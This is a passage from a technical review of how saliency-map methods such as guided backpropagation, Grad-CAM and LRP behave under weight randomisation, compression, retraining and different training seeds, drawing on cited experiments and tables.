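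This is a copy of the patch, apart from its brightness. Guided backpropagation never gives a filter a negative coefficient, so the copies add up. In the input gradient, half of the output weights are negative, so the copies mostly cancel. With 1000 filters and $c=1$, the guided sum has a component of about 159 along the patch. The same component of the input gradient averages zero and has a typical size of 22.

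Nie and colleagues prove that in a random network with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of the class being explained, while the input gradient approaches random noise. The number of filters needed grows with the size of the patch each filter covers, so the small filters of convolutional networks help to make guided backpropagation maps crisp. For 3 × 3 colour filters, on the order of a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. The argument also extends to deeper random networks.

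After training, the filters no longer point in all directions, so some patches activate none of them and disappear from the map. Guided backpropagation then recovers only part of the image. That part consists largely of outlines, because early filters in trained networks respond mostly to edges.

Adebayo and colleagues show how edges can arise even without training. Their example applies a single 3 × 3 filter to a greyscale image, followed by a ReLU, and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are on. In a flat area the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The ordinary input gradient therefore traces edges in this network, and because every output weight is positive, there are no negative signals for guided backpropagation to remove.

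If guided backpropagation mostly redraws the image, its maps for different classes should look alike even when the network is fully trained. Nie and colleagues found that, for a picture of a tabby cat, a trained VGG-16 gave almost the same map for randomly chosen classes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared the maps for the classes to which VGG-16 assigned the highest and lowest probability, using 1000 ImageNet images. For guided backpropagation, the correlation between the two maps was close to 1. This is strong evidence against the method because it doesn't rely on comparing a working network with a broken one.

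Other methods that discard negative signals have a similar weakness for a different mathematical reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, study layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide the class score among the units of each layer in turn, down to the pixels. One common version passes down only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Multiplying many such matrices gradually erases the difference between the signals that entered at the top. Suppose that every layer uses the matrix

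$$Z=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and that the signals for two classes start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of zero. After one layer the similarity is 0.80, after two it is 0.98 and after three it is 0.997. The last layer decides which class wins, but by the time its signal reaches the pixels it can do little more than rescale the map. In an image with a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the LRP maps for the two animals were practically identical.

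This proof does not cover guided backpropagation, whose clipping depends on the signal itself, so Sixt and colleagues rely on the earlier theory for that method. Their experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 do include it. Of the eight methods with modified backward rules that they analysed, only DeepLIFT kept the information from later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT lost the information too, which is good evidence that discarding the interaction causes the loss.

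*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps are still useful because they represent the input information that the network uses in its decision, though they should not be read as scores for the pixels. It also objects that earlier theories describe known failures without predicting new behaviour. This view of the maps could explain why they have helped people find misleading patterns in data. But it does not justify the usual interpretation, that a bright pixel matters for a particular class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of saliency methods, still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the randomisation test.

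### Chest X-rays and heart recordings

Guided backpropagation has nevertheless passed a version of the test. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied cascading randomisation to Inception v3 networks that detect pneumonia or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. They measured the SSIM between the maps from before and after randomisation. They set the passing threshold for each method at the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of its maps from the trained network, with each pair showing two different X-rays. A method passes if randomising the whole network changes its map at least as much as switching to another patient does.

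| | Pneumothorax: SSIM after randomisation | Pneumothorax: threshold | Pneumonia: SSIM after randomisation | Pneumonia: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |

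XRAI, the last method in the table, divides the image into regions and ranks them using integrated gradients. It failed on both datasets.

Guided backpropagation passed on pneumothorax by 0.004, far less than the standard deviation of 0.076. The input gradient failed on the same images despite its lower SSIM, because each method has its own threshold. The threshold is higher, and so easier to pass, for a method whose maps look alike for all patients. Chest X-rays all show the same body parts in roughly the same position, which may well raise some of the thresholds.

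Guided backpropagation passed the test, but its map stayed above the threshold until the random weights reached the bottom layer. Replacing all the layers above that one, including those that classify the patient as healthy or ill, changed the map less than switching to another patient did. This agrees fairly well with the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which the lowest filters determine how the image is redrawn and the later layers have little effect. The result therefore conflicts less with the original experiments than the pass alone would suggest.

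The choice of measure also affected the input gradient. An earlier paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), used the same pneumonia data but measured Spearman correlation and overlap with boxes drawn around the diseased areas. By these measures, Grad-CAM changed a great deal, while the input gradient did not degrade significantly. With SSIM and the new threshold, the input gradient passed on the same data.

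In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran the cascade on a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms (ECGs). For all 12 saliency methods, the Pearson correlation with the original map fell within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's accuracy. For most methods, the correlation ended near zero. For guided backpropagation, the input gradient and SmoothGrad, it fell more slowly, and some correlation remained when the whole network was random.

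This failure is much milder than guided backpropagation's on photographs, but this time the input gradient failed too. An ECG has a few sharp peaks and long, nearly flat stretches, so even a random network may give high scores to the same moments in the heartbeat as a trained one. Signs may matter too, because Arends and colleagues used the software package Captum, which by default returns absolute values for the input gradient. Two unrelated gradients can have correlated absolute values if both are large at the peaks. The experiment used only one trained network, so it is hard to know how far the result extends to other diagnoses.

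### Adding a ceiling and a floor

A correlation of 0.3 between the maps from before and after randomisation is hard to interpret without a baseline. It is a large drop if the method produces nearly identical maps each time it is run on the intact network, but no drop if those maps also correlate at 0.3 or less.

In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, Valerio and Ticona (2026) kept the weights of six pretrained image networks fixed and trained 25 small classifiers, called heads, on top of each. They used the correlation between maps from two halves of the 25 heads as a ceiling (0.950 to 0.983) and the correlation between maps of different images of the same class as a floor. When they replaced the trained head with a randomly weighted one, the correlation with the original map fell to between 0.025 and 0.191, and for two networks it was below the floor. The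 maps came from Grad-CAM for the three convolutional networks and from a related product of gradients and activations for the three transformers.

The same study shows that a map can fail partway through the cascade and pass at the end. LeGrad, a gradient method designed for transformers, still had correlations of 0.938 to 0.958 after the last block was randomised, even though this changed the predicted class for 4 to 8 of the 12 test images, depending on the network. But the correlation fell to around zero once all the blocks were random. Anyone who tested only the fully randomised network would have missed the problem, as with guided backpropagation on chest X-rays.

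Randomisation can also produce blank maps, which can't be compared with others. For one of the convolutional networks, the full cascade produced a blank Grad-CAM map for 8 of 12 images. Grad-CAM replaces negative totals with zero, so if random weights make every total negative, the map is blank and its correlation with any other map is undefined.

Methods with random steps need a ceiling even more, because their maps can vary between runs on the same network. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAMS, which searches for a small mask that preserves the network's output. The correlation between masks from different explainer seeds was about 0.83 to 0.87. The correlation between masks from a trained network and a fully randomised one averaged 0.278 over 100 images, and the selected regions had an overlap of only 0.042. The random search can explain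 at most a small part of this drop, so the masks depend on what the network has learned.

### Criticisms and repairs

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the task can distort the test's results. In MNIST images, for example, the digit is the only object. A trained network and a random one both respond to its strokes, so their maps may be similar even if the saliency method is sensitive to the weights. Their experiments on simple tasks they designed showed that some of the original conclusions may result from the choice of task rather than from the saliency methods.

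The objection is convincing for digits and may well apply to ECGs, but it is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation. ImageNet photographs have plenty of background that a map could highlight, and the method also fails to distinguish between classes for the same image and trained network.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder and colleagues (2023) object to the order of the cascade. It begins at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights and feature maps for most of the test. They show that channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output after all the layers above them have been randomized.

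Suppose a layer has one feature map with the value 10 on a dog and another with the value 1 on the grass. If we draw the two class weights independently from the same normal distribution, the dog's contribution is larger in absolute value about 94% of the time. A faithful map of the partly random network should therefore still highlight the dog. Some similarity to the original map is correct and should not count against a method.

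Their second objection concerns the similarity measures. A method that doesn't use the network and returns new random noise each time would score very well, because its maps never resemble each other. More generally, the test favours noisy maps over smooth ones. Binder and colleagues found that it ranks saliency methods differently from tests of faithfulness to the network's output, and they conclude that it is unsuitable for ranking methods. A ceiling like that of Valerio and Ticona would reveal the problem with the noise generator, because its maps would disagree even with the weights unchanged, but it would not solve the problem with the order of the layers.

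Hedström and colleagues (2024) propose two fixes in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. The first averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input before the comparison, so that speckle affects the score less. The second randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, since the map of a random network should be more disordered than that of a trained one. This removes the need to choose a layer order or a similarity measure. A noise generator would fail this test, because its maps are just as disordered before randomisation. But if the bright area moves from the dog to the grass and keeps its shape, the test misses the change, because the complexity stays the same even though the explanation is completely different.

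In the original paper, Adebayo and colleagues claimed less for the test than many of its users do. They present it as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, and describe their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Most of the criticism does not undermine this use of the test. A map that hardly changes when the class-deciding layers are randomized cannot help anyone find faults in those layers. But small differences between the scores of two methods that both respond to the weights mean very little.

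### What a pass establishes

Passing shows that a map depends on the trained weights, but the map can still be wrong. Reversing the sign of every score in a method that passes makes the most important pixels the least important. This doesn't change the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps, so the reversed method passes too. Valerio and Ticona therefore call passing "a weak guarantee" and do not claim that their maps locate signs of disease, since no veterinary specialist had checked the maps.

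Passing the randomisation test also does not show that a map is stable under small weight changes. The test compares the trained network with a randomised one that can no longer classify, which is a much larger change. The input gradient passed the original test, but it can still shift abruptly when a single ReLU unit switches off, even if the score barely changes.

Failing the test can make a map look more reliable in other experiments. In the chest X-ray study, XRAI's maps stayed most similar to the originals when the weights were randomized, and also agreed best between two separately trained networks.

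## What happens when trained weights are changed only slightly?

Most changes to trained networks alter the weights far less than replacing them with random numbers does. For example, an engineer may compress a network to fit on a phone, or a bank may update its model with this year's loan applications, while accuracy stays roughly the same. Anyone who checked the saliency maps before such a change has to decide whether to check them again.

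### Random noise

The most direct test of stability is to randomly change the trained weights and recompute the map. One way is to add noise to each weight. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically changes a weight of 0.5 by 10% and a weight of 0.01 by 500%. Another way is to multiply each weight by a random factor close to 1, which changes large and small weights by the same proportion.

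An ideal experiment would measure both accuracy and map similarity as noise in the weights increases. Few researchers have published even some of these measurements for Grad-CAM, and none seem to exist for guided backpropagation. Theory cannot replace them, because guided maps can react too strongly to some weight changes and not at all to others.

*A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques* reports one of the few direct measurements. It added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the weights of a small convolutional network and of VGG16, then compared the highest-scoring 10% of pixels before and after. In the small network, the average overlap was about 0.06 for Grad-CAM and 0.08 for LRP. Two random selections of 10% of the pixels would overlap by about 0.05, so the Grad-CAM overlap was barely above chance. In VGG16, however, Grad-CAM was strongly robust to the same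 noise, so the stability of a saliency map depends on the network as well as the method.

Noise of 0.05 may also be too large to count as a slight change. A layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels commonly starts training with weights that have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so this noise could be nearly as large as the weights. If the noisy network no longer classifies well, a low overlap may only reflect that loss of accuracy.

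In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) added noise to one layer at a time in small networks trained on financial data. They wanted to make explanations more consistent, so they averaged many noisy copies of each network and compared the averages with each other. Input gradients were most sensitive to noise in the first layer, while noise in later layers never significantly improved their agreement across averages. Accuracy was a poor predictor of how the gradients changed. Because the study compared averages, its results do not show how much the map of a single noisy copy differs from the original.

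### The worst change and a typical one

Heo and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned networks to produce misleading maps with little loss of accuracy, but their result doesn't show how likely a random change in the weights is to have the same effect.

For small changes, we can put a limit on the difference. Suppose that a map has $k$ entries and the network has $N$ weights. To first order, a weight change $d$ alters the map by $Jd$, where $J$ is the matrix of the map's derivatives with respect to the weights. Let $s$ be the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch any change. The worst change of a given length then alters the map by $s\lVert d\rVert$, while a change of the same length in a random direction typically alters it by at most

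$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}\;\lVert d\rVert$$

This is because the map can respond to at most $k$ independent directions, while a random change spreads its length evenly over all $N$ directions. In a ResNet-50, which has about 25.6 million weights, a random change therefore has at most 1/13 of the worst-case effect on an input gradient with 150,528 entries, and at most about 1/720 on a Grad-CAM map with 7 × 7 cells. The formula ignores the jumps when ReLU units switch, so it's only a rough guide for input gradients.

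Heo and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet50. The altered maps mostly stayed altered, and accuracy declined at about the same rate as in the original network. One would expect this if only a few directions of weight change led back to the original maps.

Ordinary changes such as compression and updating are not necessarily harmless, because they do not move the weights in random directions. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that removing weights generally harmed a network's training loss more than random changes of the same size. The effects of compression and updating therefore need to be measured separately.

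### Compression

Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest. Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values, such as 256 values for 8-bit numbers or 16 for 4-bit numbers. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the outputs of the original.

Quantisation and pruning move the weights by very different distances. Suppose that a network's weights follow a bell curve and that quantisation rounds them to evenly spaced values within four standard deviations of zero. Rounding to 8 bits then moves the vector of all the weights by about 1% of its length, and rounding to 4 bits moves it by about 15%. Pruning the half of the weights closest to zero moves it by 27%. Pruning the closest 95% moves it by 85%, which is a large change even though the network may stay accurate.

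In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) reported early measurements of how compressing a network changes its saliency maps. They trained a VGG16 on Pascal VOC photographs, each of which can contain several kinds of object, and compared Grad-CAM maps before and after compression. To prune the network, they ran 16 rounds of removing 20% of the remaining weights and fine-tuning for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), until 97% of the weights were gone. They compared maps only for images that the compressed network classified correctly.

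| | Mean average precision | Cosine similarity to original map | Map peaks on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 91.8 | 1 | 80.2% |
| Pruned | 87.4 | 0.79 | 75.4% |
| Pruned, with map matching | 90.0 | 0.92 | 79.3% |
| Distilled, half the channels | 83.8 | 0.71 | 72.0% |
| Distilled, one eighth of the channels | 76.9 | 0.56 | 67.3% |

The predictions weren't quite intact after pruning. Mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks the images that contain each object above the others, fell by 4.4 points. The similarity of 0.79 is also less reassuring than it looks, because Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so even unrelated maps have a positive cosine similarity. For two maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1, it would be about 0.75. For unrelated Grad-CAM maps, it is probably lower, since many of their cells are zero.

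The distilled networks started from random weights, so their maps are better evidence about training a new network than about slightly changing a trained one.

Park and colleagues matched the maps by adding a penalty during fine-tuning for differences between the old and new Grad-CAM maps. This raised the similarity from 0.79 to 0.92 and also improved the predictions. Equally sparse networks with nearly the original maps therefore existed, but ordinary fine-tuning did not favor them.

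Quantisation changes the weights less and involves no retraining. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantised five image networks that they had fine-tuned to tell pizza from steak or motorbikes from bicycles. Their algorithm chose rounded weights that kept each layer's outputs close to the originals. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the effect on Grad-CAM maps varied greatly between networks.

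| | Correlation, 8-bit | Correlation, 4-bit | Top-20% overlap, 8-bit | Top-20% overlap, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Two random selections of 20% of the pixels would overlap by 0.11, so even the least stable maps kept much of their structure. LIME's scores changed more than Grad-CAM's in every network except DenseNet161, although LIME's random sampling may explain some of the difference.

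Rabbi and colleagues attribute the differences in stability to design, such as the dense connections in DenseNet161. Size is also a plausible explanation, because random errors cancel better in wide layers and the two least stable networks are also the two smallest, with about 3.5 and 5.3 million weights in their standard versions. The experiment tested only one network per design, so it cannot separate the effects of design and size.

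Class scores can also change greatly while accuracy stays stable. On one example image, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.54 after 8-bit quantisation. Part of the change in its saliency maps may therefore reflect a change in its predictions.

When quantisation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, the average correlation between the maps was negative for every network, ranging from −0.63 to −0.05 for the 8-bit food classifiers. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the network had started using different evidence. But if each map explained the class its own network predicted, some negative correlation would be expected even without such a change, because evidence for one class, such as steak, counts against another, such as pizza.

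Quantisation changed the maps but did not generally make them worse descriptions of the quantised networks. Rabbi and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring blocks of an image first and measuring how quickly the network's confidence fell. They then revealed the same blocks on a blurred image and measured how quickly confidence rose. A faithful map should produce a large gap between the two results. For Grad-CAM on EfficientNet-B0, the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.31 after 8-bit quantisation, even though these maps had changed the most. A user who wants to understand the quantised network should therefore compute new maps from it instead of reusing the old ones.

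Pruning without retraining can change saliency maps drastically if enough weights are removed. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) removed the smallest weights from networks trained to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and photographs of skin. Grad-CAM maps stayed almost identical at low levels of pruning and collapsed at high levels, as did the predictions. There was little sign in these networks of maps failing long before accuracy did. By contrast, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) cites *Evaluating explanation robustness to model pruning* (Tan, 2024) as reporting that pruning without fine-tuning can collapse explanations while predictions stay stable.

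Khalid and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse at 95% pruning. In ResNet-50, the last feature maps were still active, but nearly all the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to weight them were below 0.0001, compared with less than 30% in the original network. It is more likely that the map changed because many of these gradients were exactly zero than because they were small, since dividing all of them by 1000 would leave a map rescaled to the range from 0 to 1 unchanged. In a ResNet-50, each of these gradients is a class weight divided by 49, the number of positions in the feature map. A single pruning threshold for the whole network could have removed nearly every weight in the last layer, which would ruin both the predictions and the map.

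Pruning also harmed predictions for rare diseases earlier than for common ones, but the maps' stability showed no such pattern. A stable map is therefore not evidence that a compressed network still recognises rare conditions.

SNIP, a pruning method that keeps the weights to which the training loss is most sensitive, preserved the saliency maps best under heavy pruning. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Khalid and colleagues applied SNIP before fine-tuning on the medical images, so the remaining weights could adapt. The networks with their smallest weights removed were not trained further after pruning.

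Retraining after pruning can improve saliency maps. Suwal and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 in stages, each time resetting the remaining weights to their initial values and training again. Accuracy was 84.2% at the start and 84.0% with 70% of the weights removed. Input gradients became more concentrated and more faithful, with the largest gain in faithfulness at 20% pruning. These measures assess each map's quality, not its similarity to the original map. Because the weights were reset, the procedure is also closer to retraining than to a slight change in weights.

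In language models too, accuracy is an unreliable guide to how faithful explanations are. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from several models and found that faithfulness could fluctuate much more than accuracy. Some of the decline in faithfulness may come from how it was measured, because the measures depend on the model's confidence, which fell as more layers were removed.

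### Updates on new data

A company that updates a model does not choose how the weights change; the new data and the training procedure determine it. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, bound the effect on input gradients in two steps. The first limits how far the weights move, from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, when someone fine-tunes a network on slightly different data:

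$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert_2\le\sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}+C$$

Here $d(D_1,D_2)$ is the total distance between the old and new data points when they are paired as closely as possible, $L$ limits how sharply the original model responds to changes in its input, and $C$ is a small constant. Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ adds the penalty $\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the training loss to discourage large weights.

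The proof starts from the fact that if the data points move only a little, the loss of the old weights exceeds the new minimum by at most about $L\,d(D_1,D_2)$. With weight decay, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so weights at a distance $r$ from the minimum have an excess loss of at least $\gamma r^2$. The old weights therefore cannot be far from the new ones. Making weight decay four times as strong halves the main term of the bound.

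The second step limits how much the gradients change for a given movement of the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, the average change is at most

$$\big(\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta\rVert_2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\phi(\theta)\big)\,\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert_2$$

where the averages run over the weights between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The path norm $\phi(\theta)$ is the square root of the sum, over all paths from an input to the output, of the squared product of the weights along the path. The maximum curvature of the activation function is $\beta$. A ReLU has a sharp corner, so its $\beta$ is infinite and the bound gives no limit at all, which fits the sudden jumps that ReLU units can cause.

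Meyer and colleagues use the bounds to predict which choices should help, not as accurate estimates. The first bound assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and that training always finds the same minimum for the same data, which is not true of neural networks in general. They tested these predictions on networks with five layers of 50 units. One dataset contained health and economic figures for different countries, and they trained the original network on data from before 2012 and the updated one on the full dataset. The networks they compared had similar accuracy.

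| Update | Activation | Weight decay | Distance moved by weights | Change in input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | ReLU | 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 |
| Fine-tuned | Softplus, low curvature | 0.001 | 1.23 | 0.070 |
| Retrained | ReLU | 0.001 | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| Retrained | Softplus, low curvature | 0.001 | 1.97 | 0.076 |
| Retrained | ReLU | 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.003 |

The retrained networks started from the same initial weights as the original. With ReLU, retraining moved the weights more than twice as far as fine-tuning did, but changed the gradients only about 23% more. So the distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how much their saliency maps differ. Lower curvature reduced the change in gradients under both retraining and fine-tuning.

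Stronger weight decay gave the largest reduction in gradient change, fifty-fold, but this raw distance exaggerates the benefit. Weight decay also shrinks the weights and usually the gradients, and two small gradients are close together even if they point in different directions. Some of the benefit is real, because stronger weight decay also improved agreement on the top five features, which does not depend on the size of the gradients.

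Meyer and colleagues added slight noise to the training data in a loan dataset with 23 features per applicant, then retrained the model. On average, only 55% of the top five features in the input gradient stayed in the top five with the same sign, compared with about 11% expected by chance. All five matched for only 1% of applicants. With SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over nearby inputs, average agreement was 94% and all five features matched for 90% of applicants, so most of the disagreement came from local irregularities in the gradient that averaging removes.

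Higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training made the gradients less stable, probably because they give two training runs more opportunity to diverge. Meyer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning over retraining, a low-curvature softplus in place of ReLU, and as much weight decay as accuracy allows. They tested this advice only on tabular datasets with at most 23 features, and image networks have thousands of times as many inputs.

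## How much do maps differ between networks trained with different seeds?

Unlike a compressed or fine-tuned network, a network trained from scratch with a new seed does not get its weights from the original. Several research groups have trained such networks and compared their maps. The maps always differed, but estimates of the difference range from slight to almost total, partly because the groups measured different things.

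### Photographs

Woerl and colleagues made the most complete measurements for gradient-based maps. They trained 30 networks for each combination of network design and dataset, then computed the SNR of the 30 maps for each image. One dataset was Imagenette, which contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, such as golf balls and parachutes, at 128 × 128 pixels. The 30 ResNet18 networks trained on it had similar accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%.

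| SNR on Imagenette | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

For the input gradient of a ResNet18, the part of the map that varies between networks is 70% larger than the part they share, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.26 between two networks' maps. The similarity is about 0.58 for Grad-CAM at the intermediate layer and 0.85 at the last layer. Grad-CAM was the only method to reach an SNR of 1 on any network; LIME and SHAP did not.

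SmoothGrad reduced disagreement much less here than on the loan data of Meyer and colleagues, where it removed most of it. But their retrained networks started from the same initial weights and had only 23 inputs. SmoothGrad averages over nearby inputs, which can't remove the difference between two networks that have learned to recognize a dog by different parts of its body.

Only some of the variation is fine speckle. Woerl and colleagues searched by eye for large differences and found an image of a golf ball for which individual networks highlighted areas that barely overlapped with the average map. Because they chose such examples by hand, the examples don't show how often differences this large occur.

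The training recipe does not seem to be the cause of the variation between seeds. The SNR of the ResNet18 input gradient was 0.79 with a different optimiser, and changing the type of normalisation only moved it from 0.694 to 0.702. Maps were also no steadier for images that the networks classified well. Since the SNR for one network design ranged from 0.589 to 0.79 across these experiments, differences of 0.1 between methods in the table deserve little weight.

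### Depth, width and nonlinearity

Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST to find out which properties of a network make its maps vary. They trained 20 networks for each combination of one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. They also added or removed ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map. Extra layers lowered the SNR, while wider layers raised it roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters, so four times as many filters roughly doubled it.

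Nonlinearity had the largest effect. The simplest networks, which had no ReLUs or max-pooling and a convex loss, had by far the highest SNR, and adding either ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it sharply. Maps varied more in networks with several linear layers, which still compute a linear function but have a non-convex loss. Linear networks have no units that switch on and off, so part of the variation must come from training runs that reach different solutions. The consistency of linear networks' maps is of limited use, however, because their input gradient is the same for every image.

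On Imagenette, the deeper ResNet101 had less consistent input gradients across seeds than ResNet18, but more consistent last-layer Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM's backward pass skips almost all of the network's layers. ResNet101 also has 2048 feature maps in its last layer, four times as many as ResNet18, which may average out some of the differences. On CIFAR-10, the order for Grad-CAM was reversed, with 1.373 for ResNet101 and 1.593 for ResNet18. But a standard ResNet shrinks a 32-pixel image to a single cell by its last layer, so a Grad-CAM map from that layer would have no spatial pattern to compare.

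### Brain scans and chest X-rays

Eitel and Ritter (*Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, 2019) trained the same three-dimensional network ten times to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The dataset had 969 scans from 344 people. Accuracy, averaged over the two groups, ranged from 83% to 90% across runs. To compare two runs, they ranked the brain's anatomical regions by saliency score in each run and counted how many of the top ten the runs shared.

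| Shared top-10 regions | Total score | Average score per voxel | Patients' total divided by healthy people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |

The 96.6% agreement for guided backpropagation partly reflects region size. A region's total score grows with its size, and large regions such as the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum received the highest totals. If one region has 100 times as many voxels as another, it ranks higher under every seed unless the smaller region's average score is more than 100 times as high. Dividing each total by region size lowers the agreement to 80.6%. The ratio of scores between patients and healthy people is probably closest to what a doctor wants to know, and it gave the lowest agreement for all three methods.

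The guided backpropagation maps also look different from run to run. Only some highlighted the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's disease damages early, and some gave high scores to the cerebellum. Each map was an average over all the patients whom the network had identified correctly, so the maps of individual patients may well differ more.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, rank the regions of each Grad-CAM map and take each region's median rank over the test set. They then correlate these median rankings between networks to check, for example, whether a network that classifies hair colour relies on the same parts of a face as one that classifies gender. They found these correlations stable across seeds. The maps for individual faces could still differ between seeds, because taking the median over 1000 faces cancels much of the variation.

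Arun and colleagues trained two Inception v3 networks on each of their chest X-ray datasets and measured the SSIM between the two networks' maps of the same X-ray. The maps were least similar for SmoothGrad, with an SSIM of 0.176 on pneumothorax and 0.270 on pneumonia, and most similar for XRAI, with 0.643 and 0.836. Guided Grad-CAM exceeded their threshold of 0.5 on both datasets, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation exceeded it only on pneumonia, and the input gradient did not exceed it on either.

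The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, because the SSIM of unrelated maps depends on how smooth they are. A better baseline is the average SSIM between one network's maps of different patients, which comes from the same researchers' weight randomisation test. For XRAI on pneumothorax, this baseline was 0.631, so two networks' maps of the same patient were hardly more alike than one network's maps of different patients. The gap was much wider on pneumonia, where two networks' maps of the same patient had an SSIM of 0.836, against a baseline of 0.646. Guided Grad-CAM's success on pneumothorax is also doubtful, since its baseline there was 0.627.

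Both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so most of their initial weights were the same. Maps from networks trained from scratch would probably be less similar.

In *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure, the share of images in which the map's highest point falls on or near an object an expert marked. They trained three networks with different seeds for each of two tasks: detecting foreign objects, such as clips, in chest X-rays, and detecting a part of the heart that should not be visible in a certain type of scan.

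| Share of hits, mean ± standard deviation over three seeds | Heart scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.7% ± 2.0 | 54.5% ± 1.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 15.2% ± 7.5 | 64.0% ± 5.3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 32.5% ± 7.5 | 64.5% ± 1.2 |

Grad-CAM's hit rate barely changed with the seed, but its maps may still have differed between networks. If two networks each have a hit rate of 55%, their maps may both hit the object in as few as 10% of the images.

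### Telling networks apart by their maps

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, reported some of the lowest consistency scores. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to identify which of two networks had produced a given map. If its accuracy for networks $a$ and $b$ is $M_{(a,b)}$ and there are $\alpha$ pairs of networks, the consistency is

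$$C = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\big|M_{(a,b)}-0.5\big|$$

If the classifier does no better than chance, $M$ is 0.5 and the consistency is 1. If it always identifies the right network, the consistency is 0.

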